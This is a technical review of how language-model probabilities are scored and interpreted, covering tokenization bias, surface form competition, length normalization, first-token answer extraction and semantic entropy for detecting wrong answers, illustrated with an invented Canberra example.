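A badly calibrated model remains unreliable even with the right token boundary. Gemma 3 4B Instruct has an ECE of about 20 points under both conventions, whereas the base model's is 1.74 with the space attached. Post-training therefore affects this model's calibration far more than the space does. But a space could easily change the result of a comparison between base models with errors of one or two points, so a reported ECE is hard to interpret without knowing exactly how the prompt ended.

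### Does a word become more probable if it has its own token?

Even when every token boundary is in the right place, the choice of vocabulary can affect what a model learns. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) ask how the probability of a string such as "hello" would change if the tokenizer had no "hello" token and split it into he/llo instead. They call this effect on the trained model tokenization bias. They consider the problem that Phan and colleagues describe to be a misuse of the tokenizer, and call it a tokenization mismatch.

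Tokenizers give single tokens to common strings, so simply comparing words with and without their own tokens would be misleading. Lesci and colleagues avoid this problem with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of an arbitrary cut-off. Since byte-pair encoding adds tokens one at a time, the last tokens added to a vocabulary of, say, 32,000 should be very similar to the first ones left out. If the average log-probability of their characters jumps at the cut-off, being in the vocabulary is the likely cause.

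The researchers trained their own models because developers rarely publish the tokens that narrowly missed being included in the vocabulary. In a model with 57 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens, the average log-probability was −7.72 nats for strings just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 for strings just outside. The gap of 2.88 nats means that having its own token made a string more than 17 times as probable. In models with 340 and 850 million parameters, the gap was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7.

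A perfect model would have no gap, because it would give each text its true probability however the tokenizer split it. An untrained model has a large gap. If it gives all 32,000 tokens equal probability, a two-token string is 32,000 times less likely than a one-token string. Training quickly removes most of the gap, but in the smallest model it began to grow again after about 2,000 of the 50,000 training steps. In the larger models, further training did not shrink it.

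These models are tiny by current standards, and the estimate applies only to strings near the cut-off. It is also an average over ordinary text, so the effect could be weaker after a question that strongly favours one answer.

Converting a model to bytes does not remove this effect, because the conversion reproduces the probabilities the model learned. Suppose a model has equally good evidence for two town names, one just inside the vocabulary and one just outside it. If the factor of 2.7 applied in full, probabilities that should be 50% each would become 73% and 27%.

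## What happens to an answer that can be worded in many ways?

Even when the probability of every text is exact, the most likely text can be a wrong answer. In the Canberra example, "Sydney" is the most likely text, at 0.35, but the three wordings of the right answer have probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, which total 0.55.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this problem its name. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to one, so each wording takes probability from the others, including those with the same meaning. One of the paper's examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a model is more likely to write "bathtub", which is not an option, so its probability doesn't count toward the correct answer. In another example, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous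 nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

### Dividing by how common an answer is

Holtzman and colleagues propose scoring each option by how much the question raises its probability:

score(option) = P(option | question) / P(option | bare prompt)

The bare prompt is a short text that sets up the kind of answer but leaves out the question, such as "because" for questions about causes. The logarithm of this ratio is called pointwise mutual information (PMI). This table applies it to the Canberra example, with invented probabilities for the bare prompt.

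| Option (invented example) | After the question | After the bare prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.35 | 0.0007 | 500 |
| "Canberra" | 0.30 | 0.0002 | 1,500 |
| "Melbourne" | 0.07 | 0.0005 | 140 |

"Canberra" now wins because "Sydney" is a more common answer to questions in general.

Holtzman and colleagues tested the ratio with eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions. The ratio came first or tied for first on 63% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. The table shows accuracy in percent for the largest GPT-3 model on six of the sets.

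| Question set | Probability | Average logprob per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The ratio does badly on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. Many right answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, which the division penalizes. In HellaSwag, a program wrote the wrong options and they often read oddly, so natural wording is a useful clue to the right answer, but the division removes it.

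To check that competition between wordings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, which asks about causes and effects. The original version compares the probabilities of "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". The reversed version compares the probability of "the bar closed" after each of the two causes, so the scored text is always the same and has no other wordings to compete with. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the logprob from about −16 to −20 in the original version but left it at about −12 in the reversed one.

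The accuracy figures are less convincing. If competition had been lowering the accuracy of plain probability, reversing the questions should have raised it. Accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, and the largest gain was 4 points. The reversed sentences may be less natural, which could have hidden some of the benefit, but this experiment doesn't establish that the ratio works by removing competition.

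### Why the ratio does not recover the lost sum

The ratio for "Canberra" uses only the 0.30 for that wording. The 0.15 and 0.10 for the other two appear nowhere in the calculation. It can still correct for them indirectly. Let s be the listed wording's share of its meaning class after the question, and s₀ its share after the bare prompt. Then

P(wording | question) / P(wording | bare prompt) = [P(meaning | question) / P(meaning | bare prompt)] × (s / s₀)

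If the question leaves the shares unchanged, s/s₀ is 1 and the splitting cancels. For "Canberra", s is 0.30/0.55, or about 0.55, but s₀ may differ because a question can easily make a full sentence more or less natural as a reply.

Even if the shares match, the result is the probability of the meaning divided by how common that meaning is as an answer, which can favour obscure answers. Suppose the test also lists "Ballarat", a smaller Australian city, with a probability of 0.002 after the question and one in a million after the bare prompt. Its ratio of 2,000 is higher than Canberra's 1,500, although the model almost never gives it as the answer.

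Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. The method gives a lower score to an answer that suits many questions, so it replaces competition between wordings with competition between questions.

### When splitting cannot change the choice

Wiegreffe and colleagues measure the split directly. For each option they take the probability of its whole meaning class, subtract the probability of the listed wording, and add up the differences:

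split mass = Σ [P(meaning class) − P(listed wording)]

If the options are "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne", the split mass is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. Nobody has a complete list of wordings for a real model, so the split mass can't be calculated exactly. But it can't exceed the probability outside the listed options, which is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 here.

If the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two, splitting cannot have changed the choice. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to other words for a puddle, "puddle" would reach only 0.45. In the Canberra example, the gap is 0.05 and 0.28 is left over, so splitting could have changed the choice.

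One way to pass the test is to list the options in the prompt. The table gives the share of MMLU questions that passed when the prompt contained both the options and eight worked examples.

| Base model | Options not shown | Options shown as a list | Options shown with letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 2.2% | 49.2% | 88.6% |
| GPT-3 curie | 0.9% | 44.5% | 93.6% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 4.6% | 66.8% | 98.4% |

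In the last column the model only has to produce a letter, which has few alternative wordings.

Removing the splitting did not reliably make the models more accurate. Across prompts, OPT 30B and curie were usually less accurate on MMLU when they put more probability on the answer options, with a rank correlation of −0.84 for both. The instruction-tuned models FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 were usually more accurate when they did so, with correlations of 1.00 and 0.98.

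The probability a model puts on the answer options probably reflects mostly whether it has picked up the format. When Wiegreffe and colleagues showed models the options without the question, the probability on the options rose by 67 percentage points on average, while accuracy rose by only 6. Adding the question raised accuracy by about 12 points and the probability on the options by 3.

They also tested Holtzman and colleagues' ratio. It always helped when the prompt did not show the answer options. When the prompt did show them, the ratio generally hurt the strongest models, which do best with that kind of prompt. For an instruction-tuned model, they recommend showing lettered options and using the probabilities without adjustment.

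### How much does the wording of an option matter?

Many tests of base models still score the full text of each option. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, had Claude produce up to five rewordings of every option and used the most probable version. Rewording only the correct answers raised the accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters by about 8 points on ARC-Easy, while rewording only the wrong answers lowered it by about 12. Four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters gained 5 to 9 points from rewording only the correct answers.

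Those figures overstate the problem, because one side gets up to six wordings and the other gets one. When every option got its best wording, the small model's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell slightly, from 72.3% to 70.5%, with 102 answers going from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. Some wordings differed greatly in probability. "Talc is softer than diamonds" had a logprob of −18.5 and "Diamond is harder than talc" had one of −10.5, which makes the second about 3,000 times as probable.

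A controlled experiment suggests that familiarity with the wording is responsible. The team trained two English models on the same documents, but one model's copy had been machine-translated into Spanish and back. On the original benchmarks, the model trained on the original text led by 2.3 points on ARC-Easy and 4.4 on HellaSwag. With the best wording for every option, it led by 0.1 points on ARC-Easy and trailed by 1.3 on HellaSwag.

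The older corrections did not do this. In a similar comparison of an English and a Spanish model on ARC-Easy, plain probability gave a gap of 5.3 points. The ratio reduced it to 4.4, while averaging per character widened it to 5.9 and averaging per token widened it to 8.0.

Scoring each option by its most likely wording deals with awkwardly phrased options, but it doesn't correct for probability being split between wordings. In the Canberra example it still picks Sydney, because the most likely wording of Canberra has only 0.30. Janeiro and colleagues also added up the probabilities of the rewordings. For the English models, this was about 0.6 points more accurate on ARC than taking the maximum, and made almost no difference on HellaSwag. If one wording is often hundreds of times as likely as the next, the sum and the maximum will be nearly equal. An even split like Canberra's may therefore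 be unusual among the options in such tests, though it could be more common in chatbots' short free-form answers.

A model is not at fault for giving two paraphrases different probabilities. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that paraphrases rarely mean exactly the same thing, so there is no theoretical reason to expect their probabilities to be equal. "It was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" explain equally well why a bar closed, but they are different claims. Anyone who adds up the probabilities of different wordings first has to decide which differences in meaning matter for the question.

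### Total, per-token and per-character scores

A longer wording also has more factors in its chain-rule product, and testers often try to compensate by averaging. The next table compares three scores, assuming that "Canberra" takes two tokens, every other word takes one, and the end of the answer counts as one. The last answer's probability is part of the 0.03 for "All other answers".

| Answer (invented example) | Probability | Total logprob | Per token | Per character |
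|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.35 | −1.05 | −0.52 | −0.175 |
| "Canberra" | 0.30 | −1.20 | −0.40 | −0.150 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.10 | −2.30 | −0.38 | −0.100 |
| "The capital is Melbourne" | 0.02 | −3.91 | −0.78 | −0.163 |

"Sydney" ranks first by total, while "The capital is Canberra" ranks first by both averages. Canberra is the right city, but averaging adds no information about which city is the capital. Per character, even "The capital is Melbourne" ranks above "Sydney", although it is far less probable. Once the model has written "The", the words "capital is" are easy to predict, so they add characters while barely lowering the answer's probability.

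The total logprob measures how likely the model is to write exactly this text. Ranking answers by it assumes that the options are about equally long or that longer ones should be penalized for their length. Averaging per token assumes that a good answer has the same average logprob at any length. The average also depends on the tokenizer, which EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* gives as the reason the group's widely used testing software leaves this method out. The software averages over bytes instead, so that scores are comparable between models with different tokenizers. This still assumes that each character of a good answer carries the same amount of information.

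Holtzman and colleagues suggest why averaging often works anyway. Byte-pair encoding tends to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so a phrase with more tokens is usually rarer. Dividing by length may therefore roughly correct for how common the answer is.

Averaging raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy by almost 20 points on HellaSwag and lowered it by 6.5 on ARC-Easy, so neither the total nor the average is a safe default. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* reports that averaging often overcorrects and favours long answers, and proposes setting a probability for each answer length in advance, then computing each option's probability under that assumption. This method showed less length bias across benchmarks than either the total or the average, without extra runs of the model.

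### When the first token disagrees with the written answer

Lettered options avoid most of the trouble with wording and length if the model begins its reply with a letter. But a chatbot may begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer, and testers who compare only the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the first position won't notice.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most likely answer letter at the first token position with the option the model chose in its written reply. They asked the models for a single letter and trained a classifier to identify the option chosen in each reply. The same research group added Gemma in a second paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). The table shows results on MMLU for instruction-tuned models.

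| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

On opinion-survey questions, disagreement between the first token and the written answer reached 66.2% for Llama 2 7B, partly because the model often refused to answer. A dummy example in the prompt also swayed the first token more than the written answer. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the model's written answers were much more evenly spread.

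Some of the disagreement comes from reading the wrong position. Llama 2 starts its replies with a space token, and Gemma usually starts with "Answer:". Wang and colleagues therefore also read the letters at the second or third token. This made the results slightly more stable when they altered the questions, but still less stable than the written answers.

In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's most likely first token was an option letter. On MMLU, this happened for 85.9% of questions with Qwen-2-7B, but only 10.7% with Phi-4-14B and 9.5% with Llama-3.1-8B. When they started the model's reply with a fixed phrase ending in "my answer is:", the share rose to 99.3% for Llama, but only to 41.2% for Phi-4.

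Ranking the letters by probability can still be informative when their probabilities are low. On the science test SciQ, Llama's most likely first token was a letter for only 2.4% of questions, yet the most likely letter was correct for 97.1%. Gemma-2-9B scored 31.8% on the same test by this method and 98.3% when its reply began with the fixed phrase. A tester should therefore check how much probability the letters have before rescaling it.

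The fixed phrase also improved calibration. For Llama on MMLU, a variant of the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.206 to 0.129. A reply can still start with the letter of an option it doesn't choose, as in "A possible answer could be C". When Cappelletti and colleagues supplied the phrase, they found fewer different continuations after the letter.

Sampling also makes probability-based and generation-based tests disagree. If the most likely option has a probability of 0.7, sampling will produce a different one 30% of the time, even if the tester measures the probabilities exactly. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of how models use people's pronouns, uses similar reasoning to derive a minimum rate of disagreement between the two kinds of test.

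When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its first token may carry almost no information about whether the answer will be right. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) describes an experiment on grade-school mathematics problems with two versions of Gemma 4 31B. Each version had to start its solution with one of its 20 most likely first tokens, and then continued freely. The base model was right 70% of the time with its most likely token and 55% with its twentieth. The instruction-tuned version gave nearly all its probability to one first token, but did almost equally well with the others. A probability near 1 at that position therefore reflects how the model usually opens a solution.

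### Questions with several correct answers

Probability can also be spread over correct answers that differ in meaning. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, asked Llama 2 to name a US president. The most likely first name had a probability of only 0.377, because the model had many correct answers to choose from. Adding up the probabilities of paraphrases, or clustering samples by meaning, would not help here, since "Barack Obama" and "Abraham Lincoln" mean different things.

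Training produces this competition. If one training example answers "Barack" and another answers "George", each raises the probability of its own name and lowers the other's. If both answers appear equally often and no others appear, the model does best by giving each name a probability of 0.5. It would also give each name 0.5 if it were completely uncertain which of the two was right.

Ma and colleagues argue that the raw logits can tell these cases apart. A high logit is supposed to mean that the model saw plenty of evidence for a token in training, so several high logits would indicate several good answers. Their method treats the K largest logits, α₁ to α_K, as counts of evidence and computes two quantities. One measures how evenly the evidence is spread over the tokens. The other measures how little evidence there is overall:

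EU = K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1)

If the evidence is evenly spread and epistemic uncertainty is low, the model supposedly knows more than one answer. If epistemic uncertainty is high, it lacks knowledge.

Adding a constant to every logit changes EU but not the probabilities. With K = 2, EU is 0.050 for logits of 20 and 18, but 0.033 for 30 and 28. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities are the same, but argue that training restrains the size of the logits, because the training loss can be rewritten as a sum in which some terms penalize large logits. However, the complete sum is still the ordinary loss, which does not change when every logit rises by the same amount.

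The constant is also the only thing the softmax discards. The full set of logprobs preserves the differences between logits, including how far the top tokens' logits are above the average. If logits contain information that probabilities don't, it must be in the constant, and the training loss doesn't give the constant any meaning.

The method still performed well. Ma and colleagues used it to predict which answers were wrong on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its AUROC was between 70% and 80% for six Llama models, 2.4 to 7.5 points higher than that of entropy, the best alternative. They also tested questions with several right answers more directly, by letting models give a tweet a second emotion label that gained credit if it was right and lost credit if it was wrong. Using EU to decide when to add a label beat the best alternative by 1.6 to 11.4 points.

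These gains could come from how the formula combines the differences between logits, or from a constant that happens to correlate with knowledge in Llama models. Subtracting the average logit at each position before applying the formula would help distinguish the two explanations. If the gains remained, the same score could be computed from ordinary logprobs, as long as the interface returned all of them.

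## Can probability be added up over meanings instead of wordings?

The Canberra table lists every answer, so it is easy to add up the probabilities of the right answer's wordings. A real model can write too many answers to list, so *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which works from a small sample of answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) refined the method and tested it on more models.

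### From sampled answers to an entropy

The method has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. Compare the answers using an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another.
3. Put two answers in the same meaning class if each implies the other.
4. Add up the probabilities in each class and take the entropy over the classes.

The entailment model needs the question as input along with the answers. On its own, "Canberra" implies nothing, but as a reply to the question it implies "The capital is Canberra". The test runs in both directions because a specific answer such as "Canberra" implies a vaguer one such as "a city in Australia", but not the other way round. To save computation, the software compares each new answer with only one member of each existing class, and starts a new class if none matches.

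If P(s) is the probability of an answer s, the probability of a meaning class c and the semantic entropy (SE) are

P(c) = Σ P(s), summed over every answer s in c

SE = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), summed over every class c

In the Canberra example, the entropy over wordings is 2.21 bits. Grouping the three correct wordings into one class gives probabilities of 0.55 for Canberra, 0.35 for Sydney, 0.07 for Melbourne and 0.03 for all other answers, counted as one meaning. The entropy over these classes is 1.42 bits. The difference of 0.79 bits is the uncertainty about how to word "Canberra", which is the entropy of the wording within that class (1.44 bits) multiplied by the class's probability (0.55).

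With only a sample of answers, one has to estimate the class probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues give two ways. The first uses the sequence probabilities and rescales them over the answers in the sample:

P(c) ≈ Σ P(s) for sampled answers in c / Σ P(s) for all sampled answers

The second, which they call discrete semantic entropy, needs no logprobs. It counts how many of the n samples fall in each class:

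P(c) ≈ n_c / n

The first formula is accurate only if each distinct answer is added to the sums once, even if it was sampled several times. Adding an answer every time it is sampled would count its probability twice, through its frequency and through its weight. With many samples, each answer's share would be proportional to the square of its probability, and Canberra and Sydney would tie at 0.49 each.

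Farquhar and colleagues also replace P(s) with the exponential of the average logprob per token, so that long answers do not score too low. This can distort the sums. With the token counts from the earlier length example, "The capital is Canberra" gets a weight of 0.68 and "Sydney" only 0.59, although "Sydney" is 3.5 times as probable. The three Canberra wordings add up to 1.97, which cannot be a probability. If the sample also contains "Sydney" and "Melbourne", rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives Canberra 0.70 and Sydney 0.21. Each new wording adds nearly as much as a common one, so a meaning gets a larger total if it has many wordings in the sample. Both papers say that length normalization has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification.

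The choice between the two formulas seems to matter little. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared them on five models and four sets of questions. The average total variation distance between the two estimated distributions ranged from 0.001 to 0.053. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) still uses the count version, but divides it by the logarithm of the number of samples so that the score runs from 0 to 1 no matter how many answers are drawn.

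### How sampling settings change the result

Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling at 0.9 and top-k at 50. The next table shows how such settings affect the Canberra example if we again treat each answer as a single step.

| Sampling (invented example) | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Others | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.42 bits |
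| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 bits |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 bits |
| Temperature 0.5, no truncation | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 1.15 bits |

Nucleus sampling removes Melbourne and the remaining answers, which lowers the semantic entropy by a third, to 0.96 bits. The model itself has not changed, so this figure describes the model and its sampler together. Anyone who flags answers above, say, 1.2 bits would flag this question only if the sampling were not truncated.

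Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each answer's probability before rescaling, which puts a meaning at a disadvantage if its probability is divided among many wordings. Canberra loses its lead, and at any lower temperature Sydney would win. Grouping by meaning cannot fix this, because the sampler changes each wording's probability before the software adds them up.

Sequence probabilities can partly undo the effect of temperature. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, vLLM and the OpenAI API typically compute logprobs from the raw logits, whatever the sampling temperature. Weighting each distinct answer by its raw probability would restore the ratio of 0.55 to 0.35 between Canberra and Sydney, while counting samples would show a tie. Neither method can recover an answer that truncation kept out of the sample.

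In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5 worked best for OPT, a family of open models from 2022, on trivia questions from TriviaQA. A higher temperature made the answers more varied, which helps reveal other meanings, but also less accurate.

Later experiments disagree on the best temperature. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), semantic entropy got better at detecting errors as the temperature rose, with one score going from 0.548 at temperature 0.3 to 0.773 at 1.4. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports almost no difference for Llama 3.2-3B on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.816 at temperature 0.6, 0.826 at 0.8 and 0.821 at 1.0. Pawar and colleagues tried five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures generally left fewer questions with all their answers in a single class, but did not consistently raise the AUROC, because some of the extra variety was unrelated to whether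 the model was making things up.

A change in temperature can therefore shift the entropy values while leaving the ranking of questions about the same. *HACK* (2025), for example, reports that more of the Mistral models' false answers looked certain by semantic entropy at temperature 0.5 than at temperature 1. An entropy threshold chosen at one temperature may not work at another.

There is much less evidence about truncation. Farquhar and colleagues write that they did not find the method particularly sensitive to the details of sampling, but their main paper gives no figures for this, and the later experiments varied only the temperature. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) compared nine ways of choosing tokens and found that the choice affects how well a model's probabilities separate good outputs from bad ones. However, all nine were deterministic, and semantic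 entropy was not tested. The Canberra example shows that truncation can lower semantic entropy a lot, but the size of the effect on real answers is an open question. It is sensible to turn truncation off when sampling to estimate semantic entropy, as McCabe and colleagues did, and to report the temperature with the result.

### How well does it detect wrong answers?

The early results were good. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from OPT-30B. On TriviaQA, the answers fell into 3.89 meaning classes on average when the model got the question wrong, compared with 1.89 when it got it right. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the classes reached 0.79. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, semantic entropy reached 0.77 and counting reached 0.66.

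Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models from 2023, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for ordinary entropy over wordings. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687.

*Semantic Uncertainty* used a less accurate formula, which averages −log P(c) over the classes found and so gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. In the Canberra example, it yields 2.82 bits instead of 1.42. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues pointed out the error and measured its effect in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (2024). With OPT-30B, weighting each class by its estimated probability raised the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.831 on TriviaQA, from 0.745 to 0.767 on CoQA, and from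 0.438, worse than guessing, to 0.864 on TruthfulQA.

Semantic entropy still works on newer models, though less consistently. This table shows its AUROC for three small models, as reported in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026). BioASQ and MedicalQA contain biomedical and medical questions.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.737 | 0.688 |
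| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.717 | 0.648 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.777 | 0.701 |

The probability of Llama's single answer scored 0.664, 0.656 and 0.690 on the same three sets. Sampling and grouping therefore helped a lot on trivia but not at all on the medical questions, of which the model got only 22% right.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. It therefore misses wrong answers that the model repeats every time, which were common in Pawar and colleagues' benchmarks. For this reason, *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, a paper on when to pass a question to another model, also looks at token probabilities.

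### Meanings the sample misses

Ten samples can easily miss a meaning. In the Canberra example, ten untruncated samples contain no "Melbourne" 48% of the time, and 35% of the time they contain only Canberra and Sydney, as they would under nucleus sampling at 0.9.

Counting samples therefore underestimates entropy on average. McCabe and colleagues borrow a correction from ecologists, who face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. The Good–Turing rule estimates the total probability of everything unseen as f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of classes that appeared exactly once. The Chao–Shen estimator uses this to scale down each observed share, and then divides each class's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a sample of this size would include the class:

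p_c = (1 − f₁/n) × n_c/n

H ≈ −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / (1 − (1 − p_c)ⁿ)

Suppose ten samples contain Canberra five times, Sydney four times and Melbourne once. The entropy calculated directly from these counts is 1.36 bits. Only Melbourne appears exactly once, so the estimated probability of unseen classes is 0.1, and the corrected entropy is 1.57 bits, which is above the true value of 1.42. If the samples instead contain Canberra six times and Sydney four times, no class appears exactly once, so the correction has no effect and the estimate stays at 0.97 bits.

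McCabe and colleagues combine the Good–Turing rule with a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on how strongly the answers entail each other. They tested the combined estimator on models including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the semantic entropy of 100 samples as the best available stand-in for the true value. With ten samples, it had lower error than plain counting and the Chao–Shen estimator in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Gemma 3 on BioASQ, the mean squared error was 1.79 with plain counting and 0.69 with the new estimator.

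McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, estimate the unseen probability differently. If a distribution gives each class u a probability p_u, a sample of n answers will on average miss a total probability of

M = Σ p_u × (1 − p_u)ⁿ

SENECA starts with a guess for M, scales down the observed shares to make room for it, and spreads M evenly over an estimated number of unseen classes. It then uses the formula to calculate how much probability a sample from that distribution would miss, and looks for the M that matches the calculated value. In simulations with ten samples, SENECA had the smallest average error of eight estimators whenever there were more classes than samples.

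Better entropy estimates have done little to improve error detection, however. McCabe and Huang tested five language models with up to 32 billion parameters on six sets of questions. SENECA and four other corrected estimators all beat plain counting, but their overall AUROCs were within about 0.0006 of each other. In the earlier study by McCabe and colleagues, estimating the number of meanings worked better than estimating their entropy. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026), which proposes another combined estimator, finds that the gains come mostly at the smallest sample sizes.

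None of these corrections solves the problem of repeated wrong answers. When all ten answers fall into one class, SENECA gives zero, as plain counting does. The corrections also estimate what the sampler might still produce. If nucleus sampling has removed "Melbourne", a million samples would not contain it, and no calculation from them can recover its probability.

Aichberger and colleagues search for the missing meanings instead. They start from one answer and rank possible token replacements by three scores: how much the original token matters to the meaning, how much the replacement would change the meaning, and how much probability the model assigns to the replacement. They make the highest-ranked replacement, discard the rest of the answer and use the model to generate a new continuation. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", for example, replacing "Einstein" changes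 the meaning, while replacing "proposed" with "introduced" does not.

Counting the new answers fully would overrepresent them, because the software forces these changes. The method weights each answer by the probability the model gave to the forced token. Forcing "Canberra" at the first step would give that answer a weight of 0.30. This simple weight depends on assumptions about which token the method is likely to replace.

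By the tenth answer, this approach had found 74% more meaning classes on CoQA than ordinary sampling. But with OPT-30B, the AUROC rose only from 0.767 to 0.768 on CoQA, compared with 0.831 to 0.840 on TriviaQA and 0.864 to 0.927 on TruthfulQA. The method also needs less computation, because it reuses the start of the first answer. Aichberger and colleagues ran these tests on the OPT models, so the results may not carry over to current models.

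### Degrees of similarity

Sorting answers into classes treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" as no more alike than "1998" and "2005". Kernel language entropy avoids this by giving every pair of answers a degree of similarity. In their implementation, McCabe and colleagues compare each pair in both directions, scoring 1 if the first answer entails the second, 0.5 if the relation is neutral and 0 otherwise. They add the two scores to get the strength of the link between the answers.

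The software then builds a matrix L from these links, with each answer's total link strength on the diagonal and the negative link strengths elsewhere. It computes the heat kernel exp(−tL), which spreads each answer's weight to similar ones, and rescales it so that its eigenvalues λ add up to one. The final score is their entropy:

−Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ

With two answers and the usual setting t = 0.3, the score is 1 bit if neither answer gets any credit for entailing the other, 0.94 bits if each is neutral toward the other, and 0.78 bits if they entail each other. Ordinary semantic entropy would be 0 in the last case. At this setting, the score is useful for ranking questions but does not estimate the entropy over meanings.

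Semantic nearest neighbor entropy also compares pairs of answers and gives a lower score when they are similar. McCabe and colleagues' version measures similarity by word overlap, so the score again depends on wording. "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Melbourne" share three of their four words, while "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" share only one. The contradictory pair therefore counts as more similar than the paraphrases.

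McCabe and colleagues ranked 11 methods for detecting wrong answers. Kernel language entropy was in the top group, together with the two best estimates of the number of meanings. The nearest-neighbor method came sixth, and ordinary semantic entropy was in the bottom group, whether computed from counts or sequence probabilities. Graded similarity can therefore improve detection, but it does not give a probability for each answer, such as 0.55 for Canberra.

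### Errors in the grouping

Entailment models make mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their model's judgements by hand and found 92.7% correct on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. McCabe and colleagues had a person group 100 answers by GPT-4o-mini to each of 131 questions, and compared those groups with the ones several automatic methods produced.

| Grouping method | Agreement, several meanings | Agreement, one meaning |
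|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini judges entailment | 84% | 80% |
| Small entailment model | 85% | 89% |
| Clustering by embedding distance, best setting | 82% | 80% |

The percentages are the share of answer pairs on which the method and the person agreed. The last column covers questions where the person judged that all the answers meant the same thing. Semantic entropy should be zero for these questions, and any disagreement raises it. If the method wrongly separates one answer out of ten from the rest, it gets 9 of the 45 pairs wrong, so agreement is 80% and the semantic entropy is 0.47 bits.

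Errors of this kind raise the estimate, while missed meanings lower it. An estimate that looks about right may therefore contain two errors that cancel, and correcting only for missed meanings could make it less accurate.

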